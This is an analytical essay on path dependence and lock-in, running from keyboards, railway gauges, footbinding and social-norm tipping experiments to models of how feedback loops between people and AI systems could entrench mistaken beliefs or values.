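In 1999 David asked why his critics were obsessed with the keyboard, a single "manifestly minor illustration", when they could have looked at nuclear reactors or pesticide-heavy farming. The question was fair, although David himself had chosen the keyboard as an example. Some of the other cases are better evidence of costly persistence, but the most popular of them, the videocassette, is probably weaker evidence than the keyboard.

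IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where Arthur wrote his first paper on the theory, still says that VHS cornered the market even though Beta was technologically better. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Beta came first. Sony launched it in 1975, about a year before JVC launched VHS, so Beta should have won if an early lead were enough to decide such contests.

VHS cassettes were larger than Beta cassettes and held more tape. The first VHS cassettes ran for two hours and the first Beta ones for only one, which is too short to record a film while you are out. People who call Beta better usually mean that it had a sharper picture. Which format was better depends on whether you judge by picture or playing time, and buyers seem to have cared more about playing time.

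Increasing returns probably did play a part later. Once more homes had VHS, rental shops had reason to stock more films on it, which gave the next buyer a reason to choose it. That could explain why Beta disappeared almost completely instead of keeping a minority of the market. But this feedback would only have enlarged a lead that VHS had already won for ordinary reasons.

### Railways that didn't fit together

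Railway gauge, which Puffert has studied in more detail than anyone, is a stronger case. The world's most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from the horse-drawn coal wagonways of north-east England. George Stephenson worked on these wagonways before he built the first main lines, and he kept their gauge. Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a wider track would be faster and steadier, so he built the Great Western Railway at 7 feet. Brunel's locomotives did better in trials held by a royal commission in 1845. But the narrower gauge already had about seven times as much track, and Parliament made it the standard for most new lines in 1846. The Great Western converted its last broad-gauge track in 1892.

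It is hard to say how much Britain lost by this. A wider gauge allows larger engines but needs broader curves and heavier works, and nobody can observe how a century of engineering would have gone with it.

The loss is much easier to see where two gauges meet. Passengers must change trains there, and workers must move goods from one set of wagons to another. This is plainly wasteful, whichever gauge is better. Puffert traces such breaks to the way railways spread. Builders of a new line usually copied the gauge of the lines they expected to connect with, so separate regions settled on different gauges. The differences became a problem only when the regional networks grew large enough to meet.

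In Australia, New South Wales and Victoria chose different railway gauges in the 1850s. Their lines met at Albury in 1883, and passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains there until 1962. Governments ran both systems for nearly all of that time, so public ownership did not solve the coordination problem in this case. Conversion may have looked too expensive in any given year. But the colonies knew about the problem in the 1850s, when they had built hardly any track, which makes this case one of the better candidates for third-degree path dependence.

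### The gauge change of 1886

Railways in the American South had mostly used a gauge of 5 feet, while most of those in the North used 4 feet 8½ inches or something close to it. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the southern companies moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track. Northern trains could then run on it. Workers had prepared for months and driven many of the new spikes in advance.

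Each railway company paid to convert its own track, engines and wagons. The companies had a commercial reason to do so, because two lines competing for traffic between North and South had already converted, one in 1881 and the other in 1885, and the rest risked losing business to them. They could act together because most of them belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which set freight rates and divided up the traffic.

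The economist Daniel Gross examined what happened next in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020). On the routes he studied, much freight moved from steamships to railways, but freight rates did not fall and total shipments did not rise. Gross argues that the cartel may have made the conversion possible, since its members could expect to keep the gains rather than lose them to competition.

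This is much the kind of remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect. The firms that stood to profit from ending a costly incompatibility found a way to do so, and the state did not have to order or pay for anything. However, it took them two decades after the Civil War, and they relied on an arrangement that Congress restricted the next year, when it banned railways from pooling their traffic. Customers gained faster and easier shipping but no cheaper freight. In Sweden, a tax on vehicles paid for the change to driving on the right, so the change did not depend on any company expecting a profit.

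### Spraying because the neighbours spray

Farmers have nothing like the southern railway cartel. Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby's *Sprayed to Death* (1996), which Puffert summarises in his survey, examines how farmers choose between spraying chemicals and integrated pest management. The latter uses chemicals sparingly and relies partly on predatory insects to eat the harmful ones. Pesticide drifts across boundaries and kills the predators next door, so a farmer surrounded by others who spray may be unable to use integrated pest management at all. The predators also spread between farms, so the method works better for each farmer when the neighbours use it too.

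A farmer in the middle of a sprayed district is therefore in the same position as a driver in a country that drives on the left. All the nearby farms would have to switch together, and the more farms there are, the harder it is to persuade them all. Learning also makes switching harder, because farmers learn much of what they know from neighbours who use the same method. Cowan and Gunby found that outside shocks, such as a new pest or an old one becoming resistant to the spray, have sometimes dislodged one method or the other, which is how a lock-in ends on David's definition.

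This case fits David's theory better than the keyboard does. The feedback comes from insects and drifting chemicals, so it doesn't depend on guesses about what typists might have learned. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedies also rely largely on an owner, and this case has none because nobody can charge everyone in a valley when ladybirds arrive.

It is still not a proven failure in their sense. Proving it would take evidence that integrated pest management is better for the crop in question by more than the cost of organising the farms. Some of the harm from pesticides also falls on rivers and wildlife, and farmers would have too little reason to avoid that harm even if their choices didn't affect each other. A tax on pesticides could deal with it without coordination between neighbours.

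### Platform contests in the laboratory

Experimenters can decide in advance which option is better, whereas historians can seldom be certain which one was. In Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), volunteers chose repeatedly between two platforms with network effects, one of which was better if everybody used it. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes the result that in sixty contests the volunteers never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Klein took this as further evidence that QWERTY effects have no economic significance.

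The result is striking, but it does not support a conclusion that broad. Even if such markets got stuck 5 percent of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance that sixty independent contests would all turn out well. More importantly, the result applies only to markets with payoffs like those in the experiment.

In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), Eirik Heggedal and Leif Helland raised the payoffs people get when the group is split between the two platforms. The best outcome was still for everyone to join the superior platform, but volunteers no longer reliably ended up there, so Hossain and Morgan's result did not hold.

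A simplified game with two players shows why this can happen. If both join the inferior platform, A, each gets 8, and if both join the superior one, B, each gets 10. If they split up, both get 0. A player should then choose B if she thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that the other will. If a player alone on A gets 7 instead of 0, both joining A and both joining B are still equilibria, and both players are still better off on B. But A is now the safe choice, because a player who joins it gets at least 7 whatever the other does, while one who joins B may get nothing. She should now choose B only if she thinks there is at least a 73 percent chance that the other will.

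A higher payoff for being alone on B can also help players switch to it. If that payoff is 6, a player needs to be only 40 percent sure that others will switch too. The value of a standard to someone who uses it alone therefore matters a great deal. A person who types on Dvorak at home gets almost the full benefit whatever everyone else uses, but a railway that changes its gauge before its neighbours may be cut off from all of them.

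Together, the two experiments show that a market with network effects can escape an inferior platform, and that whether it does depends on details that a historian would find very hard to measure. They can't show how often real markets get stuck, because the volunteers faced a clear choice, saw the results quickly and could change their minds without retraining or rebuilding anything. A typist with ten years of practice, or a railway with a thousand miles of track, has much more to lose by switching first.

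## How values differ from standards: no owner, no price, no fixed yardstick

A railway company could buy new wheels to change its gauge, and a typist could pay for lessons on another keyboard, but someone who wants their society to change its religion or give up slavery can't buy anything comparable. Liebowitz and Margolis concede this at the end of their 1998 article. They write that individual citizens had no choice of government for much of history, and that slavery was not a voluntary transaction. People may not even recognise some social arrangements as choices. In such a world "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence".

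Part of the trouble is that nobody owns an alternative such as religious tolerance, whereas a better video format has an owner with a reason to promote it. Liebowitz and Margolis think the bigger problem is that the necessary deals are impossible. If an army controls everything a country produces, the people who would gain from a change have no enforceable way to "pay off" the despots.

They are less sure about the law, where lawyers who argue for new legal theories may act somewhat like entrepreneurs. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how American states wrote their laws on limited liability companies, and found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. So people can sometimes pass over an early leader even without a market. But a legislature can copy a better statute from a neighbouring state fairly easily, and it is much harder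 for a society to adopt its neighbour's religion.

### Why politics is slow to correct itself

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) leaves it to economists to decide how far-sighted markets are. But he points out that the critics' remedies rely on property rights, patents and capital markets, which no investor could have set up at a profit. Whoever founds a country's courts, for example, receives only a tiny part of what the courts are worth to everyone else.

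An employee with an unpleasant boss can look for another job, which limits how unpleasant a boss can be. A citizen often can't leave an unpleasant government, and no rival government is competing to serve the people it dissatisfies. Bad government is also harder to notice, because politics lacks "the measuring rod of price". A firm that makes the wrong product loses sales, whereas the effects of a bad education policy may take twenty years to appear, mixed up with everything else that has changed in the meantime. Pierson adds that people tend to absorb evidence that fits their political outlook and filter out the rest, so the outlook is path dependent too.

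Politicians also have less reason than investors to look far ahead. An investor who expects a company to do well in ten years can buy its shares now and sell them at a profit once others expect the same. A politician who reforms pensions loses votes at the next election, and the benefits come under a successor. Pierson quotes a 1981 remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, that he saw no point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

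All this makes good institutions last as well as bad ones, so an institution's survival is little evidence of whether it is good. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on large American voluntary associations, which found that ten of the 40 founded before 1900 still enrolled a substantial share of the population a century or more later. Members may have stayed because they liked these associations or because they were stuck with them.

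Pierson accepts that a government can order everybody to change at once, as Britain's did with the metric system, but he thinks governments will rarely manage this when switching is expensive. Sweden's switch to driving on the right was an exception.

His argument applies only partly to values. People don't need a two-thirds majority to change their minds about divorce, as they might to change a constitution, and they can leave a church more easily than a country. But moral opinions have no price either, and people filter evidence about them at least as much as evidence about pensions.

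The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in a 2003 article, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, why it is difficult to buy out the powerful. Suppose a ruler takes 10 a year from a monopoly that costs everyone else 30. The citizens could offer him 20 a year to end it, and both sides would be better off by 10. But if he gives up his power along with the monopoly, he can't make them keep paying. If he keeps his power, he can take the 20 and bring the monopoly back. A court would enforce an ordinary contract, but here one of the parties controls the court.

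The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this reasoning. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when committing meant handing over political power.

Buying out the powerful can work if someone has authority over both sides. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners, who could trust it to pay. It paid the enslaved people nothing. They had the most to gain from abolition but could not have bought out the owners themselves, because they owned nothing to offer.

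Any test based on what people would pay for a change has a serious problem, because the amount depends on what they already own. In a slave society, the dispute is about who may own whom. If a reform has to compensate everyone who loses by it, the slave has to pay the owner for being freed. Liebowitz and Margolis's own measure, the total of gains and losses, doesn't require compensation, but it still requires putting a number on freedom.

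### Norms that people follow but dislike

Many bad arrangements survive without a despot enforcing them. People may follow a norm they privately dislike because everyone else does, or because they grew up with it and think it right. An outsider might see the same behaviour in both cases. The remediability test works reasonably well when people privately dislike the norm, because they already agree on what would be better.

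Footbinding in China may have been a norm of this kind. Mothers began binding their daughters' feet when the girls were about six to eight, bending the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapping the foot until it was about four inches long. The girls were in extreme pain for years, and perhaps one in ten died. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argues that parents did this to secure a proper marriage for their daughters. If everyone expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, a family that stopped on its own would ruin its daughter's prospects, even if every other family also wanted to stop. Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish the practice in 1665 and again in 1847.

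In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it provided husbands for daughters with unbound feet. Western women set up a national society in Shanghai in 1895, and a Chinese one founded two years later eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be figures for successive generations of girls, since older women could not get their natural feet back.

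Mackie explains the change with a diagram. The invented numbers below reproduce it, showing the value of each choice to one family, depending on how many of 100 other families have given up binding. Natural feet become more valuable as more families accept them. Bound feet also become slightly more valuable, because they bring more distinction when fewer women have them.

| Other families with natural feet | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
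|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, before the campaign | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 12 | 15 |
| Natural feet, before the campaign | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Binding, after the campaign | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Natural feet, after the campaign | 5.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 25.5 |

At first every family binds and gets 10. A family that stops alone gets 4. If 30 others stop too, it gets 10, so a group of about that size can stop together without being worse off. The group still needs the pledge, because any member could get 11.5 by going back to binding. Mackie writes that this temptation disappears once the group is big enough to break even, but with these numbers it lasts until 40 other families have stopped.

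The group now campaigns, telling people that foreigners don't bind their daughters' feet and explaining the harm that binding does. As a result, everyone values binding 1.5 less and natural feet 1.5 more. The tipping point falls from 40 families to 20, and since 30 have already pledged, the rest now do better by joining them. Public opinion could have shifted for years before this without visibly changing what families did, so Mackie advises reformers to measure attitudes rather than behaviour.

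If this account is right, footbinding in its last decades was a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition. Before the campaign, moving from all bound to all natural feet would have been worth 14 to each family, far more than a pledge costs to organise. The pledge was also private ordering, as they would have hoped, but nobody profited from it. The missionaries and reformers acted from conviction, which isn't among the critics' reasons for expecting a remedy. People had also been binding feet for centuries before anybody thought of the pledge.

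### Did the pledges end footbinding?

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates doubt that marriage was the main reason for footbinding. They interviewed nearly 1,800 elderly women in rural China and found, as CNN (2017) reported, that the practice lasted longest where making cloth at home still paid, and declined there once cheap factory cloth arrived. Girls started spinning at about the age when their mothers bound their feet, and a girl who can't run about is more likely to stay at her work. In their book *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, they explain that outsiders easily overlooked this labour because it was done inside the home.

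*Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018) analysed two larger surveys, of 4,973 women in Sichuan and 2,710 in eleven other inland provinces. Girls who did handicraft work, especially for sale, were more likely to have bound feet. Knowing of a ban as a girl made no detectable difference. According to earlier research cited in the paper, for most of the early twentieth century binding did not significantly affect most women's chances of marrying, or of marrying into a better-off family.

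That last finding is less damaging to Mackie's account than it looks, because parents act on what they expect, and a false belief that nobody will marry an unbound girl can sustain a convention as well as a true one. A bigger problem for his account is that women still believed footbinding would get them a better marriage while the practice was dying out, when he holds that those expectations had to change first.

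Mackie had seen some of Gates's work before he published his article. He replied that both explanations could be right, since families weighed a daughter's marriage against the work they needed from her. The pledge societies were strongest among the urban elite, while the surveys cover mostly poor women in inland villages, where binding ended decades later. Also, what a girl knew about a ban is only indirect evidence of what her parents knew. The pledges may well have ended footbinding in the cities, but the evidence favours factory cloth as the explanation for its end in the villages.

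If factory cloth ended footbinding, the practice ended through an outside shock, as David's theory of lock-in would predict, rather than through a deliberate correction. It would also mean that families were not longing to escape the practice. Parents got useful work from it, while the girls, who were about five on average in the surveys, bore the pain. A test that asks whether *families* would pay for a change leaves out the girls, whom the practice hurt most.

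There is more direct evidence of reluctance for female genital cutting, which Mackie thinks is the same kind of convention. In a 1980 survey of 70 female and 40 male university students in Somalia, 60 percent of the women thought it should be abolished, but 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. Those shares add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent of the women held both views. Among the men, the figures were 58 and 50 percent, so at least 8 percent held both.

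Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had invented the pledge without having heard of his article. He reports that it succeeded in Malicounda and that nearby villages copied it. Like the Chinese pledge, it was a public promise, but neighbours can't see whether a family has kept it as easily as they can see whether a girl's feet are bound.

### How many people does it take?

It is hard to tell from historical cases how large a dissenting group has to be to change a convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues varied the group's size in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the computer paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, and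 they saw only their partner's choice. Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary players were using it at the end. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group with one more confederate.

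A quarter of the group is enough because people judge by recent experience. The researchers' model assumes that a player remembers about twelve rounds and uses whichever name was more common in them. If confederates are 15 percent of the group, the chance that seven or more of a player's last twelve partners were confederates is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 percent, it is about 1 in 70. A player who has such a run switches to the new name, at least for a while, which makes the next person slightly more likely to switch too.

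Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Nobody in their experiment was attached to the old name the way people are attached to a religion. When they biased simulated players towards the established name, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but the simulation did not test how real believers behave.

The experiment also doesn't show whether societies tend to move to better norms, because neither name was better than the other. The same method could presumably replace a good convention with a bad one. The researchers mention reports that the Chinese government pays people to steer online conversations while posing as ordinary users.

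In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler describe an experiment in which an established norm became harmful as players' preferences gradually moved away from it. Each player had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the disadvantage of being out of step with others. The researchers used a threshold model to predict what would happen. *Social Tipping Points and Forecasting Norm Change*, a column about the experiment, explains that in such models a person's willingness to deviate depends on how many others already have. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would tip in 96 percent of the experimental societies.

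For example, suppose a woman prefers the new norm by 2 but loses 6 whenever she meets someone who follows a different norm. She will switch once she expects more than a third of the people she meets to have switched. If the penalty is 10, she will wait until she expects more than 40 percent. If it is 2, she loses nothing by going first.

In some of the experiments, the players set this penalty themselves and set it too high, so norms that no longer suited them persisted. Typists who switch keyboards can't agree to abolish the hundred hours of retraining, whereas the shame of having an unbound daughter exists only because other people inflict it. If an economist counts that shame against changing the norm, the norm will look more efficient the more harshly people punish those who break it.

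The people who started a change in these experiments tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others did. A pledge makes the first move less risky, so it may bring in people who would otherwise have waited, but it won't work everywhere. In another threshold model, from *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same campaign can tip a norm, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on what people care about and how much of a burden the new behaviour is for them.

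### Norms that people have learned to approve of

Pledges don't help when people like the norm they have. Mackie cites a survey of Chinese city-dwellers, which found that parents had chosen the spouse in 54 percent of marriages between 1900 and 1938, but in 1 percent between 1977 and 1982. Many people in the later group would regard this as progress. Some of their grandparents probably thought young people were throwing away a sensible custom, and they could have said so without being pressured.

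Suppose that in society X parents choose, and in society Y people choose for themselves. People who live in X rate X at 8 and Y at 5, while people who live in Y rate Y at 8 and X at 4. Each rating is the amount a person would pay to live that way, and switching systems costs each person 1.

If the people in X changed to Y, they would give up something they rate at 8 for something they rate at 5 and bear the cost of 1, so by their own values they would lose 4. The people in Y would lose 5 by changing to X. Neither group would pay to move, no entrepreneur could sell them the change, and no law could bring it about at a net benefit. By the remediability test, then, there is no failure in either society, and whatever accident of history put one in X and the other in Y would count as harmless path dependence.

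The drivers who kept left agreed with drivers in countries that kept right about which side was better. Because both groups used the same yardstick, it made sense to ask which system was better and whether the difference was worth the cost. In the marriage example, however, each system produces the yardstick by which people judge it. David's proposal to compare whole paths instead of end points has the same problem, because the people whose benefits he would add up change their minds along the way about what counts as a benefit.

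Companies know that early experience shapes what people want. Pierson cites the National Football League, which worried in the 1990s that American children were turning to basketball and soccer. A former television executive working for the league said the aim was to put a football in children's hands by age six, if possible, before anybody gave them a basketball. A child who grows up loving either sport has no complaint about having been steered toward it.

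### Before the change or after it

Judging whether X or Y is the better system requires a yardstick. The obvious candidate is people's current preferences, which the remediability test normally uses. Using them respects people's own views of their lives, but almost any system that is good at teaching people to approve of it would pass this test. The test also leaves out children who have not yet learned to prefer either system, although they will live with the result longest.

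One could instead judge a change by the preferences people will have after it. This would have justified Sweden's switch to driving on the right, which most people opposed beforehand and favoured afterwards, but it gives a strange result in the marriage example.

| Yardstick | Net gain from moving X to Y | Net gain from moving Y to X |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences before the move | 5 − 8 − 1 = −4 | 4 − 8 − 1 = −5 |
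| Preferences after the move | 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 | 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 |

If we judge a change by the preferences people hold after it, X should change to Y, and Y should then change back to X. A society that followed this rule would switch back and forth forever, losing 1 each time. A ruler could also abuse the rule to justify any policy by making sure that people were grateful for it afterwards.

A more cautious rule, which works well for picking out clear improvements, counts a change as an improvement only if people gain from it by both sets of preferences. Neither move in the table qualifies. The end of footbinding probably would, at least where Mackie's account holds, because many parents already wanted to stop and hardly any of their descendants want to start again.

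It is a poor rule for deciding that nothing is wrong, since it rejects any change that people's existing values oppose. If most people in a slave society believe in slavery, abolition may fail the test even if their grandchildren would be glad of it. The rule also doesn't always give a consistent direction. Suppose people raised under A rank three systems in the order B, A, C, people raised under B rank them C, B, A, and people raised under C rank them A, C, B. If switching is easy enough, the moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A are each a gain both before and after the move.

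### Preferences with a suspicious history

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from Aesop's fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person has come to want something less because it is out of reach, without noticing why. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has. He objects to judging a society by how well it satisfies adaptive preferences, because the society's own restrictions may have produced them, as when a woman who has never been able to refuse a husband says she wouldn't want to.

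This suggests counting only preferences that people formed without manipulation or undue pressure. But upbringing shapes everyone's preferences. A child in Y, surrounded by songs and films about romantic love, has no more say in what she learns to want than a child in X. To call one upbringing manipulation and the other education, we need some idea of what a good upbringing is, and people in X and Y will disagree about that too. Discarding a suspect preference also doesn't tell us what to put in its place. The woman in X might have wanted something else if she had grown up differently, but what she would have wanted depends on where we imagine her growing up.

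False beliefs are easier to deal with. Mackie describes "belief traps", in which testing a belief seems too risky for anybody to try. He reports that the Bambara of Mali believe contact with the clitoris during sex will kill a man, which gives them good reason not to test the belief. Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, told an interviewer that they urinated normally. When she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes, which was normal among the women they knew.

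We can give less weight to preferences that rest on mistakes like these without having a theory of manipulation. We can ask what people would want if they knew the facts, and in some cases we can tell them the facts and see whether their preferences change. This works best for practices that people defend on grounds of health or safety. It won't settle the marriage example, where people on both sides may know all the facts about divorce rates and loneliness and still care about different things.

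### Standards that don't depend on preferences

Many people would say that footbinding was wrong whether or not anybody objected to it, because it crippled children. On this view, some moral standards hold regardless of what a society approves of. They would let us call a value inferior even when everyone holds it, which no yardstick based on preferences can do reliably. They also explain why abolishing slavery looks like a correction and not just a change of taste.

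It is hard to know which moral standards to judge a society's values by, because the people applying those standards were also shaped by a society. Those who defended slavery often thought they were morally right. If a society has locked in a mistaken value, its members will probably use that value when they check for mistakes. Some moral judgements are still less doubtful than others. A rule against breaking children's bones has support from very different moral traditions and requires few other assumptions. A rule that people must choose their own spouses depends much more on how one weighs independence against duty to family. An objective moral standard is therefore most useful in extreme cases, where people already tend to agree without one.

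The remaining option is to judge how a society forms and revises its values instead of the values themselves. One would ask whether people in X can hear the case for Y, criticise the custom without being punished, and refuse a match their parents have chosen, and whether people in Y may let their parents choose. A society could then have something wrong with it even though nobody can say whether X or Y is better. If it stays open to criticism and keeps its choices reversible, its members have at least a chance of noticing its mistakes.

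But a fair procedure can produce a bad result, since people can debate freely and still agree to something cruel. Using fair procedure as the yardstick isn't neutral either. Someone who believes that obedience to tradition is a virtue may regard constant criticism of it as a harm, and could reasonably complain that the rules favor open debate from the start.

Reversibility isn't always desirable. In 1865 the United States put its ban on slavery into the Constitution, so removing it takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Few people think the ban would be better if an ordinary majority could lift it. Fair procedures alone don't determine which values a society may make hard to change, so anyone who judges a society by its procedures still has to decide that.

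## How feedback between people and AI could entrench inferior values

The loop in which AI systems learn people's values, reinforce them and learn them again could entrench a value without anybody intending it. Each new version of a system would repeat the value with more apparent support, and users might take this as evidence that the value is right. Qiu and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a loop would stop a whole population from correcting a mistake.

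### Counting an echo as evidence

Their model has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as the temperature of a lake. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each person takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains some random error, and averages it with all their earlier ones.
2. They combine this private average with the AI's latest estimate.
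3. The AI combines everyone's beliefs into a new estimate and announces it.

The sensible way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the evidence behind it. If you have taken ten measurements and a friend has taken thirty, your friend's average should count three times as much as yours. But if your friend's thirty include your ten, you will count your own measurements twice. The same double counting happens in every round of the model, because the AI's estimate already includes people's earlier beliefs, people's beliefs already include the AI's earlier estimate, and neither side subtracts its own contribution.

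Trust, in this model, is a discount on someone else's evidence. A trust of 0.1 means treating thirty measurements as if they were three. Suppose the AI's estimate contains an error with the weight of one measurement. Each person takes in the error, discounted by their trust in the AI. The AI then takes it back from all *N* − 1 people, discounted by its trust in each of them. After one round trip, the weight of the error is

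(*N* − 1) × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI.

If this number is above 1, the error returns with more weight than it started with. With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101, and if both trusts are 0.1, the number is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or exactly 1. At this threshold, a small change in trust can determine whether the error gains weight.

| Both trusts | Weight after one round trip | Weight after ten round trips |
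|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | about 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | about 38 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that at or below the threshold everyone's belief approaches the truth, although in their simulations people at exactly 1 became overconfident on the way. Above it, the chance of reaching the truth is zero. New measurements keep arriving, but at a steady rate, while the echoes of the first ones multiply. The group settles on a value determined mostly by its earliest evidence and grows ever more certain of it. (The published theorem uses the symbol for people's private averages. This must be a slip, because those averages always approach the truth.)

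There is some evidence that language models treat repeated reports as new evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no answer from a set of reports. When they added eight reports that only repeated earlier ones, the models' estimates shifted by about as much as going from 50 to 73 percent confidence. Extra training on the difference between repeated and new evidence removed about 90 percent of the shift. However, the prompts stated where every report came from, which ordinary web text seldom does.

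### How wrong the group would be

A belief counts as false in the theorem if it never becomes exactly right, so the error could be tiny. If both trust values are 0.12 and the AI takes measurements too, as the paper's equations allow, the group's final error will typically be about 4 percent of the error in a single measurement. The error is this small because averaging a hundred people's early measurements already gives a good estimate.

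The loop does more harm when the early evidence has a bias that later evidence lacks. Suppose everyone's thermometer reads 2 degrees too high for the first twenty rounds and works perfectly after that. People who ignored the AI would gradually average the mistake away. With both trusts at 0.12, the group's estimate would stay almost 2 degrees too high forever. Arthur made a similar point about technologies that suited the conditions of their time and then proved hard to replace. A loop between people and AI could preserve a moral view that was reasonable when the first models learned it, long after people had found good reasons to drop it.

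How easily a group crosses the threshold depends on how the AI weighs evidence from many people. If it counts a million users as a million separate sources, even very slight trust is enough. If it gives them all together the weight of one person, its trust in each is 1/(*N* − 1), and the number of people cancels out. The group then crosses the threshold only if people give the AI's evidence more weight than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a poll of 5 million may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. They also prove that the result can still hold when trust varies between people and changes slowly.

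In this model, a person who stops listening to the AI loses nothing and soon has a more accurate belief, whereas a typist who changed keyboard layouts alone gave up the benefits of the common standard. People keep listening because they don't realise that they are counting their own evidence twice, so the situation is closer to Mackie's belief traps than to a coordination problem. Once somebody does realise it, the outcome would count as third-degree path dependence under Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, because explaining the mistake takes little effort compared with the harm of being wrong forever.

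Inferior values are harder to abandon, because friends and employers may punish a dissenter, and a moral question may have no equivalent of the lake's true temperature to show that a society's answer is inferior. Feedback between people and AI could still make people overconfident. Someone who hears her own opinion from a system that millions of people use may conclude that most decent people agree with her.

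The model also leaves out most of the ways people correct each other. It has only one AI adviser, whose claims nobody can check against another source, and the people never talk to each other. It can therefore show what would happen without competition or criticism, but not whether either would break the loop. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data might pull people away from a false belief, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

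In the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people start with some evidence and then repeatedly average their neighbours' views with the output of an AI that keeps retraining on everyone's views. They always reach a consensus, which is more accurate the closer it is to the average of the original evidence. When the population is split into a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves, conversation alone gives the majority too much influence. An AI that retrains quickly feeds that distortion back to people, and virtually no way of weighting the two groups in its training data makes people more accurate across the full range of conditions the paper considers. If retraining is slow enough, some weightings do.

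For example, suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally. If the majority gets more than 80 percent of the weight in training, people end up less accurate than they would have been without AI. So conversation doesn't necessarily correct the loop, and can introduce the distortion that the AI amplifies. But nobody in this model receives new evidence after the start, whereas in practice criticism often works by introducing new evidence.

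### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people, and gave each an opinion on a question from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four questions were whether public debate had become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court.

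In each round, another copy of the model, playing an expert, read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people, who had been told how much to trust the expert, consulted it and revised their opinions. A larger model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four questions, the opinions started spread out and then bunched together near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the average started near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all the opinions were close to 0.9.

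This shows that a trusted summary of a group's own opinions can eliminate disagreement among simulated people. It supports the mathematical model less than it seems to, because double counting should keep a group near its early average, not move it from the middle to one end. The language model's own leanings may explain that movement, since the same model played everyone. Real people may also be harder to homogenise. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance of diversity and creativity.

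Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models on a free website. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They used a language model to pick out the concepts in each conversation, and arranged more than 5 million of these in a tree, from general to specific. They counted users' messages as diverse if the concepts in them were far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

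The results were mixed. Value-related diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. A feedback loop should also make diversity fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each switch to a version trained on newer human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes that the researchers could examine. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

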